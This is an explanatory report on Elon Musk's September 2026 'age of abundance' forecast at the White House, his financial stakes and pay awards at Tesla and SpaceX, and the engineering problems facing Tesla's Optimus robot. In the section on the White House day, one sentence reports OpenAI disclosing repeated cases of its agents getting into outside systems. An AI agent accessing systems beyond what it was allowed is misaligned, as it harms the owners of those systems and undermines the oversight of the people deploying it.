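# Elon Musk's September 2026 abundance predictions and his business interests in Tesla's Optimus robot and xAI

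## What Musk said at the White House and which companies he runs

Elon Musk is the chief executive of Tesla, which makes electric cars and is developing the humanoid robot Optimus, and of SpaceX, which launches rockets and owns the artificial intelligence developer xAI. On 29 September 2026, he stood beside President Donald Trump outside the West Wing of the White House and told reporters that robots and superintelligence (AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks) would most likely bring an "age of abundance" with a "universal high income".

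Musk's companies are also trying to sell robots and AI. Company filings, pay agreements and share prices can mostly settle whether he had a financial stake in his forecast of a world of robots and superintelligence. How much that matters is harder to judge. Someone who profits when other people believe a forecast has a reason to make it sound likelier or nearer than it is, so listeners have a reason to trust his confidence less. But a financial stake should only reduce the weight they give his word, since what robots will be able to do in 2035 doesn't depend on who owns shares in them. Someone who stands to gain from a prediction may also have invested because he believed it.

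### The day in Washington

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*, reported for the Associated Press that Trump administration officials celebrated a "Golden Age" at a daylong AI event in the capital. Trump and Secretary of State Marco Rubio presented America.gov, a new chatbot that helps people navigate government services, and Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. Invitations had listed Musk and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to CBS News' *Trump to headline "Golden Age" event with top officials, tech executives* (2026). Musk made his forecast later, at a different location.

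Trump hosted a midday lunch at the White House with House Speaker Mike Johnson. Thirty-one people had accepted, including Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and the administration sent Vice President JD Vance, several cabinet members and NASA head Jared Isaacman (Stanciuc, 2026, *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests*). Trump posted a seating chart online that showed Huang on his right and Musk on his left.

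The guests had reason to want good news from the lunch. AFP's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) describes Washington turning against AI as voters who fear losing their jobs press lawmakers to slow it down and OpenAI discloses repeated cases of its agents getting into outside systems. Earlier that month, Musk had called for giving safety measures time to catch up. The executives signed a voluntary safety accord, and Trump told the press that companies should police themselves.

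Trump also signed an executive order that day making "super intelligence" the term for AI across federal agencies, as reported in *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (The News International, 2026). He had decided that "artificial" made AI sound fake, Stanciuc explained. "It's not AI, it's SI," he told a reporter who asked about AI outside the West Wing.

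That correction comes from the transcript of the press session, Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026), which also gives word counts and speaking times. The session ran for about 32 minutes and 6,215 words. Musk spoke for 94 seconds and said 294 words, more than any other executive, though Zuckerberg came within eight words of him. Newspapers from Mumbai to Dubai carried Musk's forecast the next morning, but nobody should expect a worked-out economic plan in so short a time, which also included his answer to a heckling reporter.

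### The argument, step by step

Musk began with "the positive benefits of AI, or SI, pardon me", correcting himself to use the president's new term (Stanciuc, 2026, *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*). He then said that "by far the most likely outcome" was an age of abundance in which people would have a universal high income, not just a basic one (Kanchwala, 2026, *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*, Free Press Journal, Mumbai).

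With "by far," Musk put abundance well ahead of every other future, including those in which AI disappoints, makes a few people rich, or goes badly wrong. In the passages that reporters quoted, he gave no date or percentage, and without a date nobody can ever show that the forecast is wrong.

Musk used medicine as his example, saying that with robots and superintelligence, everyone in the world could have "better medical care than anyone here, including me". He is among the richest people alive, so his standard is roughly the best care that money can buy today. He didn't explain how this would happen. In *Elon Musk*, an article for Gulf News in Dubai, Hilotin (2026) writes that software could diagnose patients at enormous scale and robots could do the physical work wherever someone installs them. Poor rural districts lack surgeons because surgeons take many years to train and mostly prefer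 to live elsewhere, limits that don't apply to software anyone can copy or robots made in a factory.

"Not if they haven't got a job," a reporter called out.

Musk replied that jobs would change, as they always had. He said "computer" was once a job title, and whole buildings of people calculated things like bank interest by hand until digital machines took over. He doubted that anyone longed to return to that work. He expected "an evolution of roles", according to Substack user Sri (2026), who transcribed a video clip of the exchange. In Kanchwala's paraphrase of the rest, Musk cited the president's point that unemployment had not risen, said demand for workers was strong, and called the most likely outcome hugely beneficial.

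The reporter had asked how people without a wage would get this care. Many Americans have health insurance only through an employer, and about 26.7 million had no insurance in 2025, according to the census figure Stanciuc cites. Even if medical care improved enormously, patients could still be charged for it. Musk answered that there would be work, which solves the problem only if his prediction is right.

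His evidence for that was the human computers, and the example is fair as history. The machine took over arithmetic, and the people moved on to tasks it could not do. But a superintelligence would by definition beat people at nearly every mental task, and a good humanoid robot would take on much of the physical work too. The precedent is therefore much more relevant to AI that does a few things well than to the world Musk was describing. The unemployment figures have the same limitation, because they reflect what employers have done with the AI available so far. The two halves of what he said are also in some tension, since there is little need for a universal income if nearly everyone keeps a decent job and wages spread the gains. People will need that income badly if robots do most of the work, but then the example of the human computers no longer applies.

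### Did he mention his own products?

Musk did not name Tesla, Optimus or xAI in any of the remarks from that afternoon that Stanciuc, Kanchwala or Hilotin quoted or paraphrased. He spoke of "robots" and "superintelligence". Sri's transcription, which runs without a break from the medical claim to the evolution of roles, includes no company name either. Together these quotations cover about 140 of Musk's 294 words. He may have named a brand in the rest, although a reporter who heard it would have had good reason to print it. Roll Call's index of the names and things that came up in the session lists none of his businesses, but this is weak evidence because the index also omits China's president, Xi Jinping, whom Trump mentioned in the first minute.

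The remarks reporters printed took the form of a general forecast, not a sales pitch. Listeners had to connect them to Musk's businesses themselves, and most presumably could. Newspapers did not always help readers make that connection. Kanchwala, for example, gives job titles for Amodei, Zuckerberg and Huang but not for Musk.

### The companies

Tesla makes electric cars and large batteries, and Musk has been its chief executive since 2008. Its shares trade on the stock market, and their price changes with investors' expectations of the company's future.

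Optimus is a humanoid robot that Tesla intends for general physical work, unlike an ordinary industrial robot, which repeats one motion in one place. Hilotin notes that Musk has said Optimus could eventually perform surgery, so it is probably what he meant by "robots" in his remark about medical care. Optimus has no shares separate from Tesla's, so Musk's financial interest in it is his interest in Tesla.

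SpaceX builds and launches rockets and sells internet access through its Starlink satellites. Musk founded it in 2002 and is its chief executive.

xAI develops the Grok family of AI models, which many people know from Musk's social network X. (The AP report introduced him to its readers as the man behind X and Grok, and left out the cars and the rockets.) Musk founded xAI in 2023, and SpaceX has owned it since February 2026, so he now controls it through SpaceX. Some documents call the business SpaceXAI; the older name is simpler.

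Tesla is trying to build the robots, then, and xAI is one of several companies trying to build the superintelligence. Musk heads both efforts.

### What the words mean

"Age of abundance" is Musk's phrase for a future in which AI and robots make goods and services so plentiful that everyone lives well. The phrase doesn't cover how to reach that future.

"Superintelligence" in Musk's forecast is best read in the sense researchers use, a machine that outdoes the best human minds at nearly everything. Since Trump's order, the federal government has used the same word for all AI, including a chatbot that helps people renew a passport. But Musk said "when you have robots and you have superintelligence", which sounds like something still to come, and his claim about medicine makes little sense under the government's definition.

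A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everybody, enough for a basic living. The idea is old and fairly precise, so its cost can be estimated. The United States has around 270 million adults, and paying each of them $1,000 a month would take about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of what the American economy produces. That is a huge sum, but a government could in principle raise it by taxing today's economy.

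Universal high income is Musk's own term for a high standard of living for everyone, rather than a basic minimum. If "high" means $100,000 a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the same calculation gives $27 trillion, which is most of the country's output. No tax could raise that much from today's economy and leave enough for hospitals, roads or new factories. A high income for everyone would need an economy several times the size, so Musk's promise about income depends on his prediction about robots.

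Musk may mean that people would be rich because prices had collapsed, whatever their income in dollars, rather than because they received cheques. Hilotin reports that he has lately suggested money could matter less once machines make most things at very low cost. The two versions would need quite different policies, since falling prices help people with no income only if prices fall to zero or somebody gives them money. Musk has used the phrase "universal high income" since at least 2023, when, according to Kanchwala, he did not explain how it differs from basic income. He still has not settled on a plan for paying it.

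### What would have to go right

Hilotin lists several breakthroughs that would have to arrive together, and adds that nobody has yet demonstrated the technology, the economics or the means of distribution on the scale Musk has in mind. With the reasons filled in, the conditions look like this:

- AI has to become substantially more capable, and dependable enough to act without a person checking each step.
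- Humanoid robots have to become reliable and cheap. A robot that fails once a day can still star in a demonstration, but a hospital ward has no use for it. And if "everyone in the world" means everyone, it has to cost less than human labour in places where labour costs very little.
- Factories have to automate far more of their work, including the work of making robots.
- Energy and computing capacity have to grow enough to run it all.
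- AI-assisted medicine has to prove better than human doctors in many fields. The claim about healthcare rests on this one; abundance in general could do without it.
- The gains have to reach people who own none of the machines, whether through wages, lower prices, public payments or a share in the ownership.

Apart from medicine, five conditions remain. If they were independent and each had an 80 percent chance, all five would come true about a third of the time, which is hard to reconcile with "by far the most likely outcome". But they are not independent. A superintelligence could help design better robots, lay out the factories and find cheaper power, so the next three conditions become much more likely if the first comes true. If Musk is nearly sure of the first, he can reasonably be optimistic about the others.

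Even if a very capable AI drafted a hundred plans for distributing its output, a legislature would still have to pass one over the objections of whoever had to pay. xAI works on the AI, and Tesla works on the robots, the automated factories and some of the energy storage. Neither company has a product that would make the high income universal, and Musk did not say who would do that in the 29 September remarks that reporters quoted.

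## What Musk owns and what his pay depends on

Musk takes no salary from Tesla, which pays him in shares instead. He never accepted the minimum-wage pay that California law required the company to offer him, and Tesla dropped it in 2019 at his request, according to its amended annual report of April 2026. A forecast that makes investors keener on robots can therefore raise the value of the shares he already owns and bring him closer to earning more. The effect on the shares he owns is much larger for now, though the effect on those he hasn't yet earned gets most of the headlines.

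### Shares and votes

Three months before the White House event, Musk filed *Schedule 13G* (Musk, 2026), a form for large shareholders, with the US securities regulator. In it, he reported holding 699,580,882 Tesla shares, or 19.9% of the company. A trust in his name holds 413 million of them. He got the other 286 million by using stock options that Tesla granted him in 2018. He can already vote those shares, but he generally loses them if he gives up his executive role before 19 January 2028.

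The 19.9% in Musk's filing excludes 423,743,904 shares that Tesla has issued for a pay award he has not earned. They are left out because the company's secretary votes them in the same proportions as everyone else's votes, so they can't change a result. Including them, Musk's 699.6 million shares make up 17.7% of all the shares Tesla has issued, but he still has 19.9% of the votes that can change a result.

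The gap between Musk's share of the company and his share of the votes is far wider at SpaceX. In May 2026 he had roughly 5 billion shares, worth about $700 billion at the $1.75 trillion valuation the company expected when it listed on the stock market, according to Fortune (2026). That is around 40% of the company, but he had 85.1% of the votes, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*, which cites the company's prospectus for new investors.

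The difference comes from supervoting shares, which carry ten votes each. Musk owned 93.6% of them. As a simplified example, suppose one person holds 40 of a company's 100 shares, each with ten votes, and the other 60 shares have one vote each. That person has 400 of the 460 votes, or 87%. *The SpaceX IPO filing is filled with AI bets, Starship dreams* (2026) reports that SpaceX expected Musk's share of the votes to fall after the listing but stay above half.

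Tesla has no such arrangement. Semafor contrasted Musk's 85% at SpaceX with his old complaint that he had too little say at Tesla. He had publicly said he would stay at Tesla only if he had at least 25% of the vote, according to *Tesla Shareholders Approve 2025 CEO Performance Award* (2025), a briefing by the pay consultants Meridian. The pay award was partly a response to that demand.

### How the Tesla award works

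Tesla's board granted the award on 3 September 2025, and shareholders approved it on 6 November with over 75% of the votes cast. It consists of 12 tranches of 35,311,992 shares each, and each tranche equaled about 1% of the company at the time. To earn a tranche, Musk must meet a market-value milestone and an operational one.

The market value targets start at $2 trillion for the first tranche and rise in steps of $500 billion to $6.5 trillion for the tenth. The last two are $7.5 trillion and $8.5 trillion. Tesla was worth about $1 trillion when the board made the grant. Its average market value normally has to reach each target over both a six-month and a 30-day period, so a brief rise in the share price isn't enough.

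There are 12 operational milestones:

- 20 million vehicles delivered
- 10 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software
- 1 million robots delivered
- 1 million robotaxis in commercial operation
- eight profit targets, of $50 billion, $80 billion, $130 billion, $210 billion and $300 billion, then $400 billion in each of three separate twelve-month periods

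"Profit" here means adjusted EBITDA, which is earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and a few other items. Those items include the cost of paying people in shares, so the expense of Musk's award doesn't reduce the profit figure. Meridian puts the starting point at $13 billion, so even the lowest target requires Tesla to nearly quadruple its adjusted EBITDA.

Musk earns the first tranche when Tesla reaches a market value of $2 trillion and has met any one of the 12 operational milestones, the second at $2.5 trillion with any two, and so on up to the last, which requires all 12. Meridian's example pairs $2 trillion with the million robots, but 20 million cars would also qualify.

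Musk could earn 11 of the 12 tranches without Tesla delivering any robots. He could also earn the first four with no growth in profit, if Tesla reached a market value of $3.5 trillion and met the four product milestones. But investors probably would not value Tesla at $7.5 trillion unless they expected a great deal from robots or robotaxis. Robots affect the award mostly through investors' expectations, and only a little through the milestone for robot deliveries.

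Musk has until 3 September 2035 to earn the shares and forfeits any he hasn't earned by then. He can vote a tranche's shares as soon as he earns it, but they don't become fully his until March 2033 if he earns them in the first five years, or September 2035 if he earns them later. Until they do, he has to remain chief executive or the executive in charge of product development or operations. He must also keep the shares for at least five years after earning them, with exceptions such as paying tax. Before he can earn the last two tranches, the directors must approve a plan he has developed for choosing his successor.

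These delays make it less plausible that a cheerful forecast in 2026 is a quick way to collect the award. Investors' enthusiasm would have to last six months to earn him anything, and Tesla's share price would have to hold up until 2033 for the shares to be worth much when he receives them. He would get the votes sooner. On the June 2026 share count, he would pass 25% of the votes with the seventh tranche, at a market value of $5 trillion, if he sold nothing and Tesla issued no other shares.

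### What counts as a robot

The robot milestone in Tesla's annual report reads, in full, "1 million bots delivered". The report doesn't define "bot", though it does define adjusted EBITDA. Robyn Denholm, who chairs Tesla's board, described the goal on Bloomberg in September 2025 as a million of "our Optimus and bots", according to a transcript Tesla filed with the regulator. That sounds broader than Optimus alone. If so, simpler machines might count towards the million, not only humanoids that can do a nurse's job.

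The report also leaves open whether a robot that Tesla puts to work in its own factory counts as delivered. If it does, Tesla could reach the million partly by using robots itself, without finding buyers who think Optimus is worth the price, and the milestone would be a much weaker test of the product. The formal award agreement would govern both points.

The robot milestone is also worded more loosely than the neighbouring ones, which require subscriptions to be "active" and robotaxis to be "in commercial operation". Robots only have to be delivered, so one that goes unused afterwards would apparently still count.

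Even on a strict reading, the milestone requires far less than an age of abundance. The American economy employs about 160 million people, so a million robots, each doing one person's work, would add well under 1% to its workforce. Musk could therefore meet the milestone even if his White House forecast turned out completely wrong.

### What a tranche is worth

The first tranche is tied to a market value of $2 trillion. Tesla had about 3.52 billion shares in June 2026, excluding the unearned award, so that value equals $568 a share. Musk must pay $334.09 for each share, the price on the day the board made the grant, and Tesla collects this by keeping some of the shares unless he chooses to pay cash. The tranche would be worth about $20 billion before that payment and $8.3 billion after it. If the share count includes all issued shares, including those in the award, the value after payment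 falls to $6.1 billion. These figures are before tax.

Tesla closed at $449.72 on 31 December 2025. A 1% rise from that price would add $4.50 to each of the 699.6 million shares Musk already owns, or $3.1 billion in total. A 3% rise would therefore add more to his wealth than the first tranche, and it would not depend on robots, a profit target or a six-month average. If the price rose to $568, his existing shares would gain about $83 billion, ten times what the tranche would bring him.

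These gains are on paper, but Musk can use them without selling his shares. Tesla lets its chief executive borrow against shares he pledges, up to $3.5 billion or a quarter of their value, whichever is lower. It also bars executives from hedging, so Musk cannot buy protection against a fall in the share price. If investors lost confidence in robots, he would lose on the same scale.

If Musk earned all 12 tranches and Tesla finished at $8.5 trillion, the award would be worth around $770 billion after subtracting the price he pays, less than the trillion dollars newspapers often report. Meridian calculated that he would end up with shares worth $914.8 billion, but its share prices imply that Tesla would have only about 3.23 billion shares. That count leaves out the award itself and the shares from his 2018 options. With those included, $8.5 trillion works out to about $2,154 a share.

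Tesla reported Musk's pay for 2025 as $158 billion. IANS's *Tesla shareholders to vote on Musk board seat* (2026) notes that this is an accounting value. About $132 billion of it is the estimated value of the award, assuming he meets every condition. The remaining $26 billion was for a separate, temporary grant that he forfeited in April 2026, after Delaware's supreme court restored his 2018 options. By Tesla's measure, he realised no pay in 2025.

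### What he had earned by late 2026

Musk had earned none of the 12 tranches by the end of April 2026, and in October IANS still described the awards as dependent on Tesla meeting its targets. Tesla's *Building a World of Amazing Abundance* (2026), material for its shareholder meeting on 3 December, reported more than 10 million vehicles delivered, about half the target, and 1.74 million paying customers for Full Self-Driving, against a goal of 10 million subscriptions. Tesla's robotaxi service had reached seven American cities, and the company was still building its high-volume production line for Optimus.

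At that meeting, shareholders backed the 2025 pay figures in an advisory vote. The vote did not approve a new award or release any shares (李, 2026, *特斯拉股东支持马斯克薪酬，董事会主席获连任*).

The vehicle target looks like the easiest one. Tesla has almost nine years to deliver fewer than 10 million more cars, or at most about 1.1 million a year. If it does, the first tranche depends only on Tesla's market value, which responds directly to what people expect of robots and AI. At the end of 2025, the share price needed to rise by roughly a quarter to reach the first market value target.

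### The takeover clause

If another company takes control of Tesla, the operational milestones no longer apply. Musk would earn the tranches justified by Tesla's market value at that moment, own those shares immediately, and forfeit the rest. At a value of $3 trillion, he would receive three tranches even if Tesla had never delivered a robot.

The Irish Times' *Musk’s trillion-dollar pay deal has a convenient escape clause* (2026) pointed out in October that the buyer under this clause could be an affiliated company. The obvious candidate is SpaceX. Tesla and SpaceX were discussing a combination in early December 2026 but had not settled terms, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026). Whether the clause applied would depend on how the companies structured the deal, and it would give Musk nothing if Tesla were valued below $2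 trillion. Above that level, the clause makes the price investors put on Tesla at the time of a deal unusually important to him.

### SpaceX's awards

SpaceX's prospectus includes two awards for Musk, both more unusual than Tesla's. The larger is a billion supervoting shares in 15 tranches of about 67 million each, according to Fortune (2026). It depends on market-value milestones of up to $7.5 trillion and on SpaceX establishing a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars.

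The second award has a computing target. Musk would get about 302 million shares if SpaceX reached a market value of about $6.6 trillion and ran data centres in orbit that delivered "100 terawatts of compute a year", according to *SpaceX S-1 Filing* (2026). The unit is odd because a terawatt measures power, which is already a rate. For scale, the world's power stations together produce about 3.5 terawatts on average. Nobody would build that much computing unless demand for AI had grown enormously, so this award depends largely on the superintelligence half of Musk's forecast.

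The same article values the two awards at about $737 billion, with $583 billion for Mars and $154 billion for the data centres. According to these accounts, neither award sets a target for robots or for the quality or sales of xAI's models. The Mars award depends on people living there, and nobody does yet, so its value is a poor guide to what Musk could gain from a forecast in 2026. As at Tesla, his existing stake is more relevant. With SpaceX valued at $1.75 trillion, each 1% rise in its share price was worth about $7 billion to him.

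### The argument before the vote

Meridian notes that ISS and Glass Lewis, the two main firms that advise big investors on how to vote, recommended rejecting the Tesla award. One cost to other investors is dilution, meaning that the new shares reduce their percentage of the company. Based on the June 2026 share count, an investor who owned 1% of Tesla before the award would own about 0.89% once Musk had earned all of it.

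Norway's sovereign wealth fund also opposed the award, according to Outlook Business' *Tesla Shareholders Approve Elon Musk’s Record $1 Tn Pay Package*. In its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2025), SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, urged shareholders to vote against the award and three directors. Laura Montoya, the treasurer of New Mexico, whose public pension fund owns Tesla shares, called the award "unconscionable" at a company she believed Musk had already badly damaged.

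Denholm replied in a New York Times interview, which Tesla filed with the regulator. "He gets nothing if he doesn't perform against the goals," she said. That is accurate about the award, although the newspaper observed that the car target did not seem very difficult. The board was right about the arithmetic of dilution, since 0.89% of an $8.5 trillion company is worth more than seven times as much as 1% of a $1 trillion one. The 2018 award was also a precedent. Tesla met the targets for all 12 of its tranches, the same number as in the new award, with market values that started at $100 billion and rose in steps of $50 billion.

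Tesla (2025) told investors in a presentation that its plan to reach "Sustainable Abundance" required keeping Musk. By April 2026, its annual report opened its explanation of executive pay with the words "Our mission is building a world of amazing abundance". Musk's forecast at the White House matched this mission almost word for word, and Tesla pays him for increases in its market value.

The dilution arithmetic depends on the award causing the growth, and the critics have the stronger argument on this point. Musk already had a very strong reason to want Tesla to reach $8.5 trillion. The 413 million shares in his trust would gain about $750 billion if Tesla rose to that value from its price at the time of the grant, even if he received no new shares. It is not obvious what further effort another $770 billion would motivate.

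The board's stronger argument was about his attention. Musk had said he might pursue other interests if he didn't get the assurances he wanted, and the directors wrote in a letter of 27 October 2025, filed by Tesla, that they "could not risk losing the best leader in the industry". The award addresses that risk because he keeps it only if he stays. But early in 2026, within months of the vote, SpaceX gave him a new package of its own, so Tesla's board was competing for his time with another company he runs.

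## Optimus: what Tesla has built and what still has to work

Tesla began making Optimus on a high-volume production line in the second half of 2026, and it does not expect to deliver any to other companies until about the end of 2027. Its engineers still have trouble with the robot's hands, gears and durability, and with the AI that controls it. Musk has described most of these problems on calls with investors.

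### Why a carmaker is building a robot

Tesla's car sales have held up better than its profits. Tesla (2026) reported delivering 486,532 vehicles in the third quarter of 2026, 2% fewer than a year earlier. But the third quarter of 2025 was a record, because American buyers rushed to use a tax credit before it expired. In the second quarter of 2026, deliveries rose 25% to 480,126, according to Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). Combined deliveries for the two quarters were almost 10% higher than in the same two quarters of 2025.

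| | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles delivered | 497,099 | 418,227 | 358,023 | 480,126 | 486,532 |
| Operating profit ($ million) | 1,624 | 1,409 | 941 | 398 | 718 |
| Research and development ($ million) | 1,630 | 1,783 | 1,946 | 2,371 | 2,760 |
| Capital investment ($ million) | 2,248 | 2,393 | 2,493 | 5,789 | 4,732 |

Xinhua's *Tesla's Q3 net profit falls 43 pct* (2026) reports that Tesla's operating profit, which is profit before interest and tax, fell 56% in the third quarter to 2.6% of revenue, even though its gross margin improved. Research and development spending explains most of the fall. It rose by $1.13 billion from a year earlier, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, while operating profit fell by $906 million.

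Tesla's income statement gives research spending as a single figure, so outsiders can't tell how much went to Optimus rather than self-driving cars or chips. Profit also fell for reasons unrelated to robots. Tesla earned $113 million from regulatory credits, which other carmakers buy to comply with emissions rules, down from $417 million. Share-based pay also rose, and the second-quarter update lists Musk's 2025 award as part of that cost.

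Tesla has been investing more slowly than it planned. *Tesla (TSLA) quietly cuts 2026 capex guidance to $20B* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's quarterly filing lowered its forecast for 2026 capital investment from over $25 billion to over $20 billion. Tesla had spent $13 billion by the end of September, so it would have to spend about $7 billion in the last three months of the year to reach even the lower figure. The budget also covers batteries, solar equipment and a chip factory, so the cut doesn't show that Optimus in particular is late.

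A successful robot could earn Tesla far more than cars do, because employers spend much more on human labour than drivers spend on vehicles. Musk told shareholders in December that Optimus could eventually bring in about 80% of Tesla's revenue. Tesla also has relevant experience making electric motors, batteries and chips in large numbers, and it has spent a decade developing software that interprets images from its cars' cameras. The first Optimus prototype used vision and navigation software adapted from Tesla's cars, according to *Musk’s Optimus robot disappoints, but his ambition might just transform the field* (Kahn, 2022).

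Kahn also reported the main objection to a humanoid. Factories and warehouses already have plenty of robots in other shapes that work well, and it wasn't clear what an unsteady two-legged one would add. Pieter Abbeel, a robotics professor at Berkeley, answered that a robot shaped like a person could work almost anywhere a person can, and at $20,000 it would cost less than one industrial robot arm. But he added that it would have to be as reliable as those arms, lasting at least ten years with little maintenance.

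### The Fremont line

Tesla stopped making the Model S and Model X to clear space for Optimus at its factory in Fremont, California. It gave up few sales, since all its vehicles other than the Model 3 and Model Y made up less than 3% of deliveries in the second quarter. *Tesla Targets 1,000 Optimus Robots Produced Weekly In Rapid Production Ramp-Up* (Schurman, 2026) reports that the conversion took 46 days.

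Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) listed the robot production lines in California and Texas as under construction, as did the second-quarter update. By the third-quarter results on 21 October, production had begun at Fremont and the first robots had come off the line, according to 李 (2026), in *特斯拉 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 7.87 亿美元，同比下降 43%*.

Tesla designed the line to make a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week. It would have to finish one every 30 seconds, day and night. Tesla's car factories together made about 36,000 vehicles a week in the third quarter. On the October earnings call, Musk said that most of the line was in place but that reaching the full rate would take at least a year because parts of the design were still changing (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*).

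Tesla hasn't said how many Optimus robots it currently makes. Its second-quarter update gives figures for cars, batteries, charging stations and self-driving subscriptions, but not robots. Schurman reports that Tesla expected to make more than 1,000 robots a week by the end of 2026, roughly ten times the second-quarter rate. That implies about 100 a week in the spring, which must have come from a smaller operation because the Fremont line didn't exist yet.

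In July, Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, cited reports that Tesla had asked its suppliers to be ready to supply parts for 1,000 robots a week in September and 2,000 to 2,500 a week by the end of the year. Those figures describe supplier capacity, not how many robots Tesla would build.

Musk calls Optimus the hardest product Tesla has tried to make in volume. Almost every part is new, so Tesla has to make it or teach a supplier how, whereas a new car can use windscreens, wheels and mirrors from companies that have made them for decades. The robot has about 10,000 unique parts, and production will go "as fast as the slowest, least likely of the 10,000", Musk said in October.

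If each of a robot's 10,000 parts independently had one chance in 10,000 of being faulty, 63% of the robots would contain at least one faulty part. Tesla therefore has to get the fault rate of nearly every part far below one in 10,000, and nobody has made these parts before.

According to Dolphin Research, which summarizes Tesla's calls for investors, the company also chose not to freeze the design before starting production. This is sensible because some manufacturing problems only show up once a line is running. It is also slow, because each change can require new tools and tests. Robots built in January may also not match those built in June.

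Tesla is building a second robot factory in Austin, Texas. Yicai reports a planned capacity of 10 million robots a year, with production starting around the summer of 2027. According to Dolphin Research, Musk has suggested that a later version could reach 50 or 100 million a year. The higher figure would exceed the number of vehicles built by all the world's carmakers, which is around 90 million a year.

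### Hands

When an analyst asked which parts of the design were still changing, an Optimus engineer named the hand as one of the most difficult pieces of hardware. Lambert reports that Musk agreed it was the main issue. The fingers have to be soft enough to hold delicate objects but tough enough for constant use. Soft materials tend to wear away faster, and unlike human skin, they don't grow back.

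Limited space makes the hand even harder to build. A useful hand needs many joints that move separately, and each needs something to drive it, a sensor to report its position and wiring that survives constant bending. Most of the muscles that move human fingers are in the forearm, and Optimus also has actuators (the motors and gearing that move joints) there. According to Dolphin Research's summary, the hand and forearm actuators are more difficult than the rest of the robot combined.

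Tesla has to design a good hand and then manufacture two for every robot, which means 40,000 hands a week at a rate of 20,000 robots. According to Schurman, the technology publication The Information reported that workers still assembled much of the hands and forearms manually, and that some of the automated stations for hands were not accurate or consistent enough. Skilled workers can compensate for a difficult design when output is low, but Tesla could not plausibly hire enough of them to build a million robots a year.

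### Gears and wear

Electric motors are good at spinning fast but bad at pushing hard, so a robot's arm, which has to move slowly and with force, needs gears to trade speed for force. The gears must also be small, light and almost free of play, the slight looseness between teeth. A tenth of a degree of play in a shoulder gear can let a hand 70 centimetres away drift by more than a millimetre, enough to miss a screw hole.

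Tesla designs its own gears for Optimus, and the engineer on the October call said their reliability was still a concern. Quantity is also a problem. Someone in the audience at the December meeting noted that each robot uses many precision gears, so a million robots would need many millions. Musk answered that Tesla was developing its own manufacturing methods, but he didn't say who might supply any of the gears, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

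Musk also said Tesla had to make sure that Optimus doesn't wear out after a month of use. Even a month of use is demanding, because a robot that grips something every ten seconds around the clock closes its hand about 260,000 times in that period. Engineers can speed up some tests by running a joint continuously, but they can't fully reproduce dust, knocks and awkward loads, so some of the testing needed to show that a robot lasts a year takes a full year.

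The forecast of abundance depends heavily on how quickly robots wear out, especially their fingers. Suppose a robot costs $25,000, the middle of Musk's 2024 estimate, and works without a break. If it lasts a month, the purchase price alone comes to about $35 for every hour of work, more than many American factory workers earn. If it lasts the ten years that Abbeel wanted, that falls to about 29 cents an hour. Electricity and repairs would add to both figures.

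### The AI and the missing data

Lambert reports that Tesla is still working through problems with the AI's architecture. The software has to turn camera images into movements of dozens of joints, many times a second, and recover when something slips. It also has to handle unfamiliar rooms and objects. Kahn asked in 2022 whether a robot that could water plants in one office would need new training to carry a box in another, which is still a good test of any humanoid.

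Videos often don't show whether a robot can adapt to changes around it. A robot repeating a recorded routine can look very capable but fail if somebody moves the table. In October, Musk made this criticism of other companies' demonstrations and promised to release, within a month or two, a video of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed in advance.

Tesla's customers supplied the company with recordings of how people drive by using their cars in many kinds of streets and weather. Optimus lacks this advantage because no comparable fleet of robots exists. Text can't fill the gap, because it leaves out physical details such as how hard to squeeze an egg when following a recipe.

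So Tesla plans to build between 10,000 and 20,000 robots and have them practise in what it calls an Optimus Academy. "We actually need to make a lot of Optimi," Musk said, as quoted by Stanciuc (2026), in *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software team, described two stages:

1. The robots learn first from watching people. Business Insider has reported that trainers at Fremont wore helmets with cameras to record themselves doing tasks. Such recordings show where a hand goes but not how much force it uses, and a human hand isn't built like the robot's.
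2. The robots then practise on their own, which Tesla calls self-play. They try a task, mostly fail at first, and Tesla uses the results to improve the software for all of them. According to 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), they will practise both in simulation and in physical spaces.

The term self-play comes from game-playing programs, which became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against themselves. Those programs had a big advantage because the rules of a game determine who won. There is no automatic test of whether a robot has folded a shirt well enough, so Tesla needs people or other software to judge millions of attempts. Practice in simulation is cheap and fast, but simulators are weakest at modeling contact with the soft, slippery and flexible things that hands must handle.

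Tesla can afford the plan. At Musk's 2024 estimate of $20,000 to $30,000 each, 20,000 robots would cost at most $600 million, a small part of what Tesla invests in a year. At 1,000 a week, Tesla would need 10 to 20 weeks to build the planned 10,000 to 20,000 robots. Tesla said in its second-quarter update that the first robots from the Fremont line would go to the Academy.

It is harder to say whether 20,000 robots will produce enough data. If each practised for 20 hours a day, Tesla would collect 400,000 hours of experience daily. Its 1.74 million self-driving subscribers would produce more than four times that if each drove for an hour a day. The cars also go wherever their owners live, whereas Academy robots will practise only in rooms that Tesla provides. But robots, unlike commuters, can repeat the difficult part of a job a thousand times.

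For the next year, rising production will mostly reflect how many robots Tesla wants for its own training, and will be little evidence of whether anyone else would pay for one. The difference between robots Tesla uses itself and robots it sells also matters to Musk, because the million-robot milestone in his pay award counts robots "delivered".

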